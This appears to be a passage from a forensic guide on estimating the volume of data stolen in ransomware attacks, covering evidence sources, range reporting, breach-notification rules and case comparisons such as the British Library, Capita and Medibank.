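Random selection becomes possible if the attackers provide a file list and the victim chooses from it. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), based on cases handled by its subsidiary Coveware, a firm that negotiates with ransomware groups, advises victims to validate samples and test claims. One way to do that is to pick files from the list at random and ask for copies. If the attackers hold a share *h* of a long list, the chance that they can supply all *n* files requested is about *hⁿ*. When they supply every one, the lowest share that remains plausible at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/*n*):

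| Files requested and supplied | Minimum share of the list the attackers hold |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

Attackers are unlikely to send 59 files for free, and three files leave a lot of uncertainty. The percentages are based on the number of files, not their size. The test works only after the victim has shut the attackers out, since otherwise they could fetch each file when it is requested. A refusal proves little because the attackers may not want to do the work.

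### What a full file list adds

A victim can learn most of what it needs to know from a genuine, complete list of the stolen files. The investigator can look up every entry in a backup, total the sizes and start working out whose information the files contain. File names alone can affect whether a victim pays. *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) describes a victim that read the attackers' list, decided that the files were unimportant and refused to pay. The attackers then published the data. Another victim received a list of archive files, concluded that the attackers had its customers' data and paid to keep it private, although it had working backups.

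Attackers can easily produce a list of files without stealing the files themselves. One Windows command can write the name and size of every file on a server to a text file, which may be only a few megabytes. Meurs and colleagues therefore consider a picture of a folder structure weak evidence of theft.

The quickest check is to compare the total size of the listed files with the amount of data that left the network. Suppose the engineering firm's attackers send a list of all 212,000 files in its shared folder, which total 412 GB. The firm's line carried 57.9 GB to the storage company, so sending all the files that way would have required compressing them to 14% of their size. Scanned letters and PDFs don't compress nearly that much, so most of the listed files did not leave by that route, although the list doesn't show which ones did.

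The dates in a file list can show that it is recycled. If staff save new files every day but the newest entry is from March 2024, well before the attack, the list probably comes from an earlier breach or an old backup. Halcyon's *Babuk2 Ransomware* (2025) found that one group appeared to support its claims with data from other gangs' earlier attacks.

A reused list can also describe a real and recent theft that a different group is now claiming. In one of the LockBit chats, a victim of the RansomHub group was puzzled to be negotiating with LockBit. The affiliate had changed groups and brought the data along. Bitdefender's *Claimed Twice* (2026) documents 49 organisations that two groups each claimed between January and June 2026, with a median of 12 days between the claims. Some had suffered two separate break-ins. In other cases both groups had probably claimed the same theft, in which case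 adding their totals would count the same files twice. Bitdefender set out to collect double claims, so its cases don't show how common they are.

A list may also be padded with Windows' own files, several copies of the same document, or folders that the attackers meant to copy but never reached. Comparing it with a backup will identify the system files and the duplicates. Lists can also be too short. Coveware's *Ransomware Payments Fall as Fewer Companies Pay Data Exfiltration Extortion Demands*, which covers late 2020, warned that attackers might not hand over complete records of what they took, even after promising them in return for payment.

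### Claimed volumes and bluffing

Attackers often give a figure for the amount of data stolen early in the negotiation. *Preliminary Insights in the Language of Extortion in Ransomware Dialogues* (Cerutti, Giacomin and colleagues) quotes a typical message from the Akira group: "We have downloaded 400 GB of your sensitive data."

Attackers have good reason to claim a theft whether or not it happened. Meurs and colleagues studied 354 attacks reported to the Dutch police and 98 handled by an incident-response company. When the researchers believed data had been stolen, the average opening demand was about €2.96 million, compared with €0.47 million without theft, and 37.5% of victims paid, compared with 28.9%. Theft may not explain the whole difference, because attackers may put more effort into stealing from victims that can afford more. It is also unclear which attacks were counted as having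 no theft, since the paper's overall figures list theft as believed in 49.6% of cases and unknown in the other 50.4%.

The paper then models the negotiation as a signalling game, in which one side knows something that the other can only infer from its behaviour. Let *V* be the extra cost of recovering without the attackers' key, *T* the harm from publication, and *L* the legal and other costs of paying. A victim will pay up to *V* + *T* − *L* if it is certain that the attackers have its data, and up to *V* − *L* if it is certain that they don't. If attackers always claim theft, the claim carries no information, so the victim relies on the general probability of theft, α, and will pay up to *V* + α*T* − *L*. An attacker with no data can therefore gain α*T* by bluffing, which is worthwhile if faking the evidence costs less.

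With the paper's values of *V* = 20, *T* = *L* = 10 and α = 0.6, the three limits are 20, 10 and 16, so a successful bluff raises the ransom from 10 to 16. Meurs and colleagues conclude that attackers will most likely claim theft whether or not it occurred. This prediction comes from assumed values, not from data on how often attackers lie. It also depends on victims being unable to check the claim, so a victim with good network records is much harder to bluff.

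The model covers whether data was stolen, but not whether attackers exaggerate the amount. The incentive to exaggerate is probably similar, because claiming 4 TB takes no more effort than claiming 400 GB. An established group takes some risk by giving a false figure, since a victim that disproves it has less reason to believe the group's other threats. Lone attackers have less of a reputation to protect, and Veeam warns that they may overstate what they hold or misjudge its value. They accounted for 17% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, up from 13% in the first.

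There is little evidence on how often attackers falsely claim to have stolen data. In some of the Dutch cases, the researchers believe the claimed theft never happened, but the paper gives no count. It describes four victims who received no evidence of theft and doubted the claim. None had data published, but two had paid because their backups were inadequate, so the lack of publication is informative only for the other two. Even for them, it is weak evidence that nothing was stolen, because police officers told the researchers that some groups publish only large victims' data. Coveware also reported groups fabricating thefts in late 2020, but did not say how many.

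The clearest numbers concern invented victims. Bitdefender counted 3,014 claims on leak sites in the first quarter of 2026, and 549 of them, or 18%, came from 0APT. A rival group later broke into 0APT's systems and published its logs, which showed that the claims were false. 0APT's download links sent an endless stream of random data, so the size of a download was not evidence of theft. But 18% would be a poor estimate of how often attackers lie to a company whose servers they have just encrypted, because one unusual group made all of those claims and its supposed victims had not been attacked.

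The size of a leak may not show how much data the named victim lost, because the attackers may have mislabelled its source. In June 2024 LockBit claimed to have 33 TB of data from the US Federal Reserve. According to SecurityWeek, the group published links to 33 TB, but the data apparently came from Evolve Bank & Trust, a much smaller company in Arkansas. ITPro's *LockBit's Federal Reserve data breach bluff failed miserably* (2024) reports that it consisted mostly of parent directories, torrent files and Evolve archives. Bitdefender considers the false label deliberate, but according to Culafi at the news site TechTarget, Evolve said LockBit had applied it "mistakenly".

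No published study appears to measure how often, or by how much, ransomware groups exaggerate the volume of data they took from real victims. Castaño et al. and Cerutti et al. both analyse the language of negotiations but do not check the claimed volumes. An investigator therefore has no standard way to adjust an attacker's figure for exaggeration and has to test each one.

Suppose the engineering firm's attackers claim to have taken 400 GB. That is far more than the 60 GB in the firewall log, but close to the 412 GB in the shared folder, which Windows displays as 384 GB. The attackers may have based their claim on the folder's size. They could also have taken more data through a route that the firewall didn't record, so the investigator should check for one before dismissing the claim.

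## Combining the evidence into a range and reporting it

By this stage an investigator may have five or six different figures for the size of the same theft. It is better to use each one as a lower or upper limit and report the range in between than to average them, because they measure different things.

### What each source measures and how it errs

| Source | What it measures | Usual error | What makes it useless |
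|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall logs and flow records | Transferred bytes per connection | 3 to 4% high because of headers; low if records are missing | The log has expired, or the data took another route |
| Internet provider's totals | Transferred bytes for the whole site | High, because they include ordinary traffic | No record of normal traffic for comparison |
| SRUM | Transferred bytes per program | Low if the PC stopped before the next hourly write; high if some traffic stayed inside the network | A server edition of Windows, or a stopped counting driver |
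| Selection size | File volume that one command would copy | High if the transfer stopped early; low if there were other commands | No backup from shortly before the theft |
| Deleted archives | Size of the staged files | High if some archives never left; low if Windows has overwritten others | Heavy disk use since the deletion |
| Storage provider's records | Data that arrived in one account | Low if the attackers also used other accounts | The provider has no records or won't release them |
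| Line capacity | The most the connection could carry | High, often many times over | Unknown timing, or a second connection |
| Accessible data | File volume that the attackers' account could open | High | No record of the account's permissions at the time |
| Proof files | Files the attackers hold | Very low | The files came from some other breach |
| Attackers' claim | Whatever the attackers chose to count | Unmeasured, but they gain by exaggerating | Nothing to check it against |

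Kroll considers network logs, usually from the firewall, the best evidence for seeing data leave. They are the best evidence of how much data left, but a recovered command or archive is much better for identifying which files left.

### Rules for the lower and upper limits

The investigator first sorts the evidence by route. An upload from one PC to one storage account is a route, and so is a download straight from the company's online document store. Four rules then apply:

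- Add totals from separate routes. If a firewall log shows a 60 GB upload and the document store's audit log shows a 12 GB download that never crossed the firewall, the total is 72 GB.
- Never add readings of the same transfer. If the firewall and SRUM each counted 60 GB for one upload, the total is still 60 GB.
- The floor is the largest total that the investigator can firmly attribute to the attacker. "Firmly" means that the program, machine and time all fit, and that no legitimate activity could explain the traffic.
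- The ceiling is the smallest of three amounts: what the line could carry, the outbound traffic that nobody can explain, and the data the attackers could reach. The theft can't have exceeded any of the three, so the smallest is the tightest limit.

Line capacity and unexplained traffic are measured in transferred bytes and accessible data in file size, so the investigator has to convert between them before comparing. Suppose a company has 100 GB of unexplained traffic, after removing headers, and the attackers could reach 300 GB of database exports. If the exports compress to 15% of their size, 100 GB of traffic could hold 667 GB of them, but the attackers could reach only 300 GB, so that is the upper limit on the volume of files stolen. Transferred bytes can still exceed the accessible data, because a file may be sent again after a failed upload.

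An investigator who has no figure for one of the three should leave it out rather than enter zero. Without a firewall log, for example, the amount of unexplained traffic is unknown. If the floor is higher than the ceiling, there is a mistake, often a wrong time zone, a wrong compression ratio or a transfer counted twice, and averaging the two would only hide the mistake.

### A worked case

Suppose the freight company whose sample files pointed to its main file server has now collected the rest of its evidence. The attackers spent five days in the network. They opened the server's shared folders from an employee's Windows 11 PC and ran a renamed copy of rclone on that PC from 18:00 Saturday until the IT manager cut its power at 06:00 Sunday. The company's internet connection can upload 100 megabits per second.

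| Evidence | Amount |
|---|---|
| Firewall log: bytes the PC sent to a storage company | 430 GB |
| SRUM: bytes the renamed program sent, up to the last write at 05:10 | 401 GB |
| The most the line could carry in those 12 hours | 540 GB |
| Selection size from the recovered rclone command | 605 GB |
| Files the attackers' account could open, all on the main server | 1.8 TB |
| Attackers' claim | 1.2 TB |

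The firewall log covers all five days, and the rest of its outbound traffic matches the company's normal pattern.

The minimum is 401 GB, the amount SRUM recorded the attackers' program sending. The firewall counted 29 GB more, but some or all of that may be the employee's own files, which sync to the same storage company, and SRUM has no records after 05:10 to show which program sent it. The maximum is the firewall's full 430 GB, because the line could have carried the extra 29 GB and the attackers had access to more than that much data.

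Both figures include headers. In a test upload from a similar PC, the firewall and SRUM each count about 3% more than the file's size. Dividing by 1.03 gives 389 GB and 417 GB. The command copied files without compressing them, so between 389 and 417 GB of files left by this route.

The true figure is probably near the top of that range. The last 29 GB went out in 50 minutes, an average of 77 megabits per second. That is close to the program's earlier average of 80, so it looks like the same upload continued until the power went off.

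#### How much of the selection left

The attackers uploaded at most 69% of the 605 GB selection (417 ÷ 605), and less if rclone resent some files. Nobody knows which files they uploaded, so the company has to treat all 605 GB as exposed.

The percentage is also a poor guide to how many people were affected. At least 188 GB of the selection wasn't stolen, but if that was mostly warehouse video, the attackers could still have taken every personnel file, so the company can't assume that 31% of its staff are safe.

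If the investigator finds traces of a second command, the files it targeted also belong in the exposed set, even though the total amount of data that left the network stays the same.

#### The attackers' claim

The claim of 1.2 TB is nearly three times the upper limit and shouldn't change either end of the range. To fit the firewall total, the files would have had to be compressed to 35% of their size, but this command didn't compress anything. The investigator should still ask for a file list and check for routes that bypass the firewall. If there is no sign of such a route, the report can state that the company's records don't support the claim.

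#### If the attackers had compressed the files

If the attackers had instead used the same filters to pack the files into archives and uploaded those, the 389 to 417 GB would be compressed data. The conclusion would then depend on the compression ratio, which the investigator can measure on the restored selection.

| Compressed size as a share of the original | Size of the archives | File volume that left |
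|---|---|---|
| 95% (mostly scans) | 575 GB | 410 to 439 GB |
| 68% (mixed documents) | 411 GB | 572 to 605 GB |
| 50% (mostly text and spreadsheets) | 303 GB | Up to 605 GB, with 87 to 115 GB of traffic left over |

At 68%, the same firewall total that indicated an unfinished upload is consistent with a complete one. Dividing 417 GB by 0.68 gives 613 GB, but the selection is only 605 GB, so the ceiling is 605 GB. At 50%, the attackers sent more data than the archives could account for. They may have repeated part of the upload or taken something else, and the investigator has to find out which before setting a ceiling.

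#### If the firewall log were missing

Without the firewall log, the size of the uncompressed upload is only slightly less certain. SRUM still gives 401 GB, and the line could have carried at most another 37.5 GB in the last 50 minutes. After removing headers, the range for that program is 389 to 426 GB.

The range for the whole theft becomes wider, because nothing now shows what other machines sent. The line could have carried 5.4 TB over five days, which is more than the 1.8 TB the attackers could access, so the upper limit is 1.8 TB. The company can say only that the attackers took between 389 GB and 1.8 TB. It can no longer dismiss the claim of 1.2 TB, and the amount of data it has to treat as exposed triples.

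Other records could narrow the range again. If the internet provider counted 440 GB more than usual over the five days, the ceiling would fall to about 427 GB, plus an allowance for ordinary variation. SRUM databases from the other PCs the attackers used would help too.

### Wording the confidence

A single confidence level for the whole theft would be misleading, because the evidence may be strong on the amount and weak on the contents. The freight company's report could give a separate level for each question:

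| Question | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did data leave? | Yes | High: the firewall and the PC recorded the same upload |
| How much? | 389 to 417 GB by this route | High for the floor; the ceiling assumes that no traffic bypassed the firewall |
| Which files? | Up to 69% of a known set of 605 GB | Moderate: other commands may have left no trace |
| Whose information? | Not yet known | None until somebody reviews the files |

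The report should define its confidence levels. For example, "high" could mean that two separately kept records support the finding and neither has a gap in the period it covers. "Moderate" could mean that the finding rests on one reliable record or several traces on one machine, and "low" that it is inferred from what the attackers could have done.

Several traces on one machine strengthen a finding only if they are independent. A keyword search, an opened folder and a document shortcut can all come from a single session, and if that session was the employee's, none of them is evidence of what the attacker did. Similarly, two analysts who read the same firewall log provide only one confirmation.

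The freight company's range consists of a lower and an upper limit, not a statistical margin of error, so the midpoint of 403 GB has no special meaning. The report should give both limits, because "up to 417 GB" alone omits that at least 389 GB certainly left the network, and "at least 389 GB" alone could suggest a much larger total. It should also state whether the figures are transferred bytes or file volume, which units they use, and which machines and hours the records don't cover. Kroll advises lawyers to ask their examiner about such gaps, including those the clean-up caused.

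Powell and Togawa Mercer (2023), in *The Cyber Investigations Guide*, recommend keeping one central account of what the company knows and which questions remain open, and basing every outside statement on it. They also suggest keeping a detailed chronology. Working from one account makes the company less likely to tell its insurer 430 GB and its customers 389 GB without explaining that both figures describe the same upload.

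The guide also covers who may see the investigator's report. In lawsuits over thefts at Target and Experian, US courts let the companies withhold forensic work because their lawyers had commissioned it to prepare legal advice. A court refused to let the insurer Premera do the same. Premera had hired its investigators before anyone found the breach. Even if a report stays private, the facts in it may have to be disclosed, so it is sensible to keep the logs and calculations separate from the legal advice.

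### "No evidence of theft" and "evidence of no theft"

"We found no evidence of theft" can be true either because nothing was stolen or because the evidence is gone. "We have evidence that there was no theft" is a much stronger claim, and it requires records that would have shown a theft if one had happened.

The difference can be put in numbers. Let θ be the probability of theft before anyone looks at the records, and *d* the probability that the records would reveal a theft if there had been one. If the investigator finds nothing, and the records would never suggest a theft that didn't happen, the remaining probability of theft is

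θ(1 − *d*) / (1 − θ*d*).

Sophos's staff confirmed theft in half of their recent ransomware cases, so 50% is a reasonable, if slightly low, starting value for θ. If the records would catch 98% of thefts, finding no evidence in them reduces the probability of theft to about 2%. If they would catch only 10%, the probability falls to 47%. The investigator can accurately report "no evidence of theft" in both cases, but has learned almost nothing in the second.

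Suppose ransomware hits a dental practice with 20,000 patients. Its firewall sends its logs to an outside service that the attackers never reached. The logs have no gaps, every machine connects to the internet through the firewall, and the largest unexplained outbound transfer is 3 MB. The practice can say it has evidence against a large theft. It shouldn't claim that no data left, because a list of 20,000 names and dates of birth could fit into 3 MB. It could fairly write, "Complete firewall records show no unexplained transfer larger than 3 MB during the attack."

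Now suppose the practice stored its logs only on the firewall and the attackers wiped them. The investigator searches the PCs and finds no transfer program, archive or ransom email with samples. "No evidence of theft" is still true, but patients would probably take it as reassurance. It would be more honest to write: "The attackers deleted the records that would show whether they copied data. We found no other sign of copying, but we can't rule it out." Officials have sometimes said there was no evidence of theft, then had to withdraw the statement when the data appeared online.

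### What regulators expect when records are missing

Under UK and EU law, an organisation must tell its regulator about a personal-data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Encryption alone can be a breach, because the organisation has lost access to the data.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) does not accept missing logs as evidence that no data was stolen. According to its guidance, *Ransomware and data protection compliance*, an organisation that finds no evidence of exfiltration may have to show which logs and other measures it used to reach that conclusion. The ICO also asks whether the organisation could have detected an upload if one had occurred, which is *d* in the formula above. An organisation without suitable logs can consider whether the attacker had the "means, motivation and opportunity" to take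 the data.

For the dental practice with wiped logs, all three are easy to establish. The attackers had administrator rights and an internet connection, they belonged to a group that runs a leak site, and they had several days. The practice would have trouble arguing that a theft was unlikely. Paying the ransom to prevent publication wouldn't change this, because the ICO tells victims who do so to presume that the data is compromised.

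The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains its expectations through invented cases. In the first ransomware case in its *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* (2021), a small manufacturer has logs of all data leaving the company and, with outside help, determines "with certainty" that the attacker took nothing. The company must document the breach but doesn't have to notify anyone, both because of this finding and because it had already encrypted its data, the attacker never got the key, and staff restored everything from a backup within hours.

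The second case concerns an agricultural company whose logs also show no data leaving. The guidelines warn that sophisticated malware can edit logs, so unless the company copied them to a central log server, a missing entry doesn't prove that no data was exfiltrated. If the details of the access are uncertain, the company should assess the risk based on the worse scenario. In this example it has to notify the regulator, mainly because it had no electronic backup and took five working days to restore its data.

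The two cases are hard to reconcile, because the manufacturer's logs could have been edited too, and the guidelines don't specify where it kept them. The think tank CIPL criticised the draft for not taking enough account of recognised principles of forensic evidence. The safest reading for an investigator is that "certainty" requires logs stored where the attacker couldn't change them.

In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) puts the burden of proof on the victim. Under the health-privacy law HIPAA, according to HHS's *FACT SHEET* on ransomware, encrypting patient records counts as acquiring them, because the attackers have taken control of the information. The department then presumes a breach unless the organisation can demonstrate a "low probability" that the data was compromised. The assessment has to cover at least four factors:

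1. what the records contain and how easily someone could identify the patients
2. who obtained or used the records
3. whether anyone actually acquired or viewed them
4. how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

Missing logs mostly affect the third factor. If the dental practice with complete logs were American, it could use them to argue that nobody copied its patient database, but it would still have to consider whether the attackers had viewed records on screen. The practice with wiped logs would have little evidence on either point, so it would normally have to notify the patients, the department and, because more than 500 people are involved, the media.

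Records that the organisation had already encrypted to the department's standard are exempt. The exemption may not help if the computer was running during the attack, because many disk-encryption products automatically decrypt files for any logged-in user, and so also for ransomware running under that user's account.

### Notifying early or waiting for a narrower estimate

Ransomware victims face much the same choice that Salour and colleagues describe for a company that lacks the logs to investigate an email break-in. The company can assume the worst and notify everyone, or assume that nobody was affected and notify no one, and either can lead to lawsuits or trouble with regulators.

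The best argument for notifying early is that people can protect themselves only if they know they may be at risk. Someone whose card details may have been stolen can block the card today, but may have lost money by the time an investigator has finished recovering archives from a disk. The rules also make it fairly easy to notify a regulator early. *Guidelines 9/2022* (EDPB, 2023) accepts approximate numbers of people and records, allows the organisation to add details in phases, and confirms that there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. By contrast, the board's ransomware examples warn that an organisation may face sanctions if it judges the risk unlikely and turns out to be wrong.

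The British law firm DPP reported its breach to the ICO 43 days after discovering it, and the delay counted against the firm. According to Burness Paull, another law firm, DPP concentrated on its computer problems and didn't consider its loss of access to personal data reportable. DPP learned that client information was on the dark web when the National Crime Agency called.

But a wide assumption can overstate the theft by a large factor. The attackers who hit another law firm, Tuckers, in 2020 encrypted 24,711 bundles of court documents. Freshfields reports that they took and published 60, or about one in 400. A letter to everyone named in the other bundles would have alarmed people whose files may never have left. Some would have paid for credit monitoring or changed their bank accounts unnecessarily, and people who receive many such letters may start to ignore them. Before publication,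 though, a firm without good records could not have known which 60 were taken, and publication doesn't prove that the attackers took nothing else.

Some data-protection authorities have also acknowledged over-reporting, according to LexBlog. The law firm Manatt argues in *GDPR* that the EDPB's simplified examples could increase the legal exposure of organisations that act on them without a thorough investigation.

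The EU is now considering a narrower duty to notify. Organisations would have to tell regulators only about breaches likely to cause a high risk to individuals, and would have 96 hours instead of 72 (Clifford Chance, 2026). The EDPB supported both changes in its February 2026 statement, *Digital Omnibus*, and expects them to cut paperwork without weakening protection. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on the wider package (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament will probably settle its own in February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), so the existing rules still apply. Even under a higher threshold, a victim without logs might still have to notify, because if it has to consider the worse scenario and the server held passport scans or medical files, the risk may well be high.

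Much of the disagreement disappears when the organisation treats the regulator and the public separately. It makes sense to notify the regulator within the deadline on the wide assumption, and to use the next days to narrow the list of people who need a letter, because the organisation can correct its report with a short update but can't take back 20,000 letters. The exception is data that criminals can use immediately. The EDPB wants organisations to warn people without delay when there is an immediate threat of identity theft, in exceptional cases even before they notify the regulator.

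The freight company could report on Monday that attackers had copied data from a server holding 1.8 TB. By Thursday, it could use the rclone command and the firewall log to narrow the exposed data to 605 GB and start working out whose information was in it. The company should tell staff on Monday that the payroll folder may have been copied, because one of the attackers' samples was the October payroll.

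## How estimates compared with data later published or recovered

Testing an estimate of how much data was stolen means comparing it with a reference set, which is the stolen data that attackers later publish or police recover. The investigator has to make the estimate before seeing the stolen files. The error is the difference between the estimate and the size of the reference set, as a share of the latter. An estimate of 80 GB is 20% low if the reference set is 100 GB.

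Very few cases allow estimates to be compared with the stolen data, because most victims never publish an estimate and much of the data is never published or recovered. Some victims give a figure only after the attackers have published the files, and that figure matches the files because it is based on them.

A comparison also has to use figures that measure the same thing. After a large theft, the public may hear a byte count from the victim's network, a claim from the attackers, the number of people affected, and an official's assurance that the thieves got nothing usable. Any of these can be right while the others are wrong. The published data is usually a minimum for what the attackers took, because they may sell some files, hold some back or fail to upload them all.

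### The British Library: 440 GB counted and about 600 GB published

The 2023 attack on the British Library comes closest to a proper test of an estimate against published data. After the Library raised the alarm, its internet provider, Jisc, found that 440 GB had left the network at 1.30 a.m. on 28 October. The Rhysida ransomware group published the stolen files about a month later. Computer Weekly's *Rhysida gang stole hundreds of gigabytes of British Library data* reports that the published set was 573 GB, in more than 490,000 files. The British Library gives the total as "some 600GB", or just under half a million documents. The Library released Jisc's count only in March 2024, after it had seen the published files, but the count came from traffic records rather than from those files.

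As an estimate of file volume, 440 GB is 27% too low. The Library equates the two figures without explaining the gap. The attackers may have compressed the files or sent some of the data in another transfer that Jisc did not identify.

Without packet headers, Jisc's count is about 425 GB, so compression would have had to shrink 600 GB of files to 71% of their size. That is possible for a mixed collection. For example, if database backups and plain text shrank to 20% of their size and everything else to 95%, backups and text would have to make up about 190 GB of the files.

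The attackers took some data of that kind when they used the Library's own administration tools to make backup copies of 22 databases. But the Library says around 60% of the copied content came from whole sections of the finance, technology and personnel teams' drives, and around 40% from a search for file and folder names containing words such as "passport". Those shares add up to about 100%, so the databases can only have been a small part of the total, unless the percentages cover only documents. The published files averaged about 1.2 MB, which would be normal for PDFs, photographs and recent Office documents, which compress poorly. The Library does not say whether the attackers compressed anything.

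The other explanation is that a further 175 GB left separately. The first sign of the attackers on the network was at 23:29 on 25 October, 50 hours before the transfer that Jisc found. Sending 175 GB over those 50 hours would take an average of only 7.8 megabits per second. Jisc found the 440 GB transfer because its volume was unusually high, and a slow transfer might not have stood out in a national library's traffic. The Library's security manager watched the activity log after an alert on 26 October and saw nothing further, but an activity log can fail to show an upload that would appear in a byte count.

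Units could account for part of the difference. The files needed to shrink only to 80% of their size if Jisc used binary gigabytes and Computer Weekly's figure is decimal, but to 69% if it was the other way round. Rhysida also claimed that the published files were 90% of what it stole, which would make the total 637 GB and widen the gap again.

Someone with lawful access to the published files could help decide between the explanations by compressing the files with common programs. A result near 425 GB would make compression the likely explanation, while a result near 550 GB would suggest a second transfer. The Library has not reported running this test.

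The Library had thought that the attackers took internal data, but the published files included readers' and visitors' details. In late November it told readers that Rhysida had accessed its customer databases, which held the names and email addresses of most users. By March 2024 it had concluded that the stolen customer databases were extracts for mailing lists, not full copies, but it could not yet analyse them exactly because it had not rebuilt the systems needed to open them.

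The Library had expected the ICO to publish its own findings. Someone asked about that expectation in a freedom-of-information request, which the ICO (2025) answered on 23 April 2025. A week later, the ICO commended the Library's openness in its *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025). It decided not to investigate further, so the Library's own review remains the main account of the theft.

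### Capita: a precise byte count that nobody could check

One of the most precise public figures for a theft comes from the March 2023 attack on Capita, a British outsourcing company. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), the attackers took about 975 GB in total. They sent 1.76 GB, including an initial 827 MB, through SystemBC, a program that relays traffic for their command channel, and the other 973 GB or so mainly through rclone. The ICO does not specify whether these figures measure bytes transferred or the size of the stolen files.

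Capita's public statements gave little idea of that scale:

| Date | Capita's account |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | No evidence that customer, supplier or staff data was compromised |
| 20 April 2023 | Around 4% of servers potentially affected, with some evidence of "limited" data theft |
| 10 May 2023 | Some data taken from less than 0.1% of servers |
| January 2024 | 1,096,942 people affected whose data Capita controlled, and 2,940,554 whose data it handled for clients |
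| September 2024 | 631,816 and 6,024,221 people, a total of 6,656,037 |

SecurityWeek reported that, five days after the first statement, the Black Basta ransomware group named Capita on its leak site and shared some files as proof. Capita acknowledged the theft on 20 April. It is unclear whether the company knew the byte count by then, because the ICO compiled its timeline from a Microsoft report dated 19 April 2023 and a Capita report from February 2024, and does not say which one the 973 GB figure came from.

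Capita's May figure of less than 0.1% of servers may well be accurate, but the share of servers is a poor measure of how much data was stolen, because a server can hold anything from software alone to millions of pension records. Capita's pensions subsidiary accounted for 5,741,544 of the people affected, or 86%.

Of the two counts from January 2024, the one for data that Capita controlled was 74% too high because it included some people more than once. The one for clients' data was 51% too low because, according to Capita, it was made without an analysis of the pension services. These errors partly offset each other, so the combined count of 4,037,496 was 39% below the later total.

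Capita's explanation for the second error seems incomplete. Without the pensions subsidiary, the final count for clients' data is 282,677, about a tenth of the January figure. Either the January figure already included many pension members or it also contained many duplicates.

Even the final total may not be a count of different people. The ICO uses "individuals" and "personal data records" for the same number, and a person could appear twice if two parts of Capita held their details. When the ICO asked how many people the attack had affected in any way, including those whose data was not stolen, Capita replied that it couldn't tell, because only its clients knew how many customers they had.

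No one has been able to check the 975 GB figure against a published copy of the stolen data. Capita says specialists who monitored the dark web found none of the data circulating or for sale. Black Basta's samples show that the group had some genuine-looking files, but not how many. Capita never gave the ICO a full breakdown of the data, so the figure can't be compared with a list of files either.

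### Findings of "no theft" and "unusable data"

The worst errors came from investigators and officials who concluded that there was no theft to measure, or that the stolen data was harmless.

In February 2022, ransomware hit Medlab, a pathology business that Australian Clinical Labs had bought two months earlier. An outside security firm found no evidence of data theft, but that June about 86 GB of Medlab's data appeared on the dark web. The leak included the health records of 223,000 people, according to the law firm JWS (2025). In October 2025, a court ordered Australian Clinical Labs to pay A$5.8 million.

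According to the court, the security firm had put monitoring software on only three of at least 127 affected computers, and Medlab's firewalls kept only one hour of logs. Logs that short would almost never show an upload, so the lack of evidence was little reason to think that no data had been taken.

Columbus, Ohio, made a different mistake in 2024 by calling its stolen data unusable. Rhysida claimed to have taken 6.5 TB from the city government and, after failing to sell all of it, published about 3.1 TB in some 260,000 files. On 13 August the mayor, Andrew Ginther, said the stolen data was encrypted or corrupted. A security researcher known as Connor Goodwolf soon showed local reporters readable files, including the names of crime victims and the Social Security numbers of police officers. The mayor accepted that his statement had been wrong, and the city later notified about 500,000 people.

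The city could easily have checked the claim before making it. Even if only 5% of the published files had been readable, opening 59 at random would have given the city a 95% chance of finding at least one readable file (1 − 0.95^59). Some of the files may have been corrupted, but that does not show that the rest were.

If all 3.1 TB of the published data came from the city, Rhysida's claim of 6.5 TB was at most 2.1 times the true amount. The claim might also have been accurate, since the group said the release was only 45% of what it had.

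Los Angeles school officials misjudged the contents of stolen files even after the files were public. The Vice Society group attacked the city's school district in September 2022 and claimed to have stolen 500 GB. When the district refused to pay, the group published a set of files that press reports also put at about 500 GB, although reporters may have repeated the group's figure. The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said there was no evidence that the files included students' psychological evaluations. In February 2023 The 74, an education news site, found such evaluations in the published set, and the district then acknowledged that about 2,000 student assessment records were in it.

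Nevada scaled back its initial account. A few days after discovering an attack on its systems in August 2025, the state said that attackers had moved some data outside its network. Its report that November said the attackers had accessed 26,408 files and packed sensitive data into a six-part archive, but investigators had found no evidence that the archive left the network. None of the data appears to have been published, which is consistent with the later account but also with a theft that the attackers never made public.

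### Medibank: a claim smaller than the alleged theft

At least one well-known claim by attackers was much smaller than the official figure, even though attackers gain from exaggerating. In October 2022, criminals told Medibank, an Australian health insurer, that they had taken 200 GB. OAIC's *Concise Statement* (2024), which sets out the Australian privacy regulator's court case against Medibank, alleges that they took about 520 GB. The criminals had not encrypted Medibank's systems, so this was extortion by theft alone.

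If the regulator is right, the claim was 62% too low. The criminals may have reported the size of compressed archives. Much of the data came from a customer database, and a database export could easily compress to 38% of its original size. They may also have counted only the files they thought valuable, or the 520 GB may include repeated transfers. The regulator's statement does not explain how the 520 GB was measured.

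The theft took place between about 25 August and 13 October. If spread evenly over those seven weeks, 520 GB would average about 1 megabit per second, too slow to stand out in a large company's ordinary traffic. On 16 October an outside analyst noticed a series of suspicious volumes, which shows that the data left in bursts. Medibank had not known until then that anyone had taken customer data, although its security software had been producing alerts since August.

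The criminals published data in stages from 9 November to 1 December. According to press reports, the last release consisted of compressed files totalling a little over 5 GB. This is far too small to confirm or refute either the 200 GB or the 520 GB figure. The release could be a selection of the most damaging records, or the customer data without the other files.

The 520 GB also remains an allegation. *Landmark decision*, a commentary by the law firm MinterEllison on the Australian Clinical Labs ruling of October 2025, describes the regulator's case against Medibank as still under way, and there appears to have been no judgment since. Customers are suing Medibank separately. In *Medibank Private Limited v McClure* (Wigney, Lee and Hespe, 2026), three judges refused in March 2026 to let the company appeal against a ruling that it could not keep outside reports on the attack secret as legal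 advice. The customers' trial will begin in October 2027, according to *Medibank data-breach trial in Australia set for October 2027* (Maguire, 2026). The reports may show how investigators arrived at a volume, but a court that accepted the figure would be judging how it was measured, without comparing it with the stolen files.

### Recovered copies and smaller published sets

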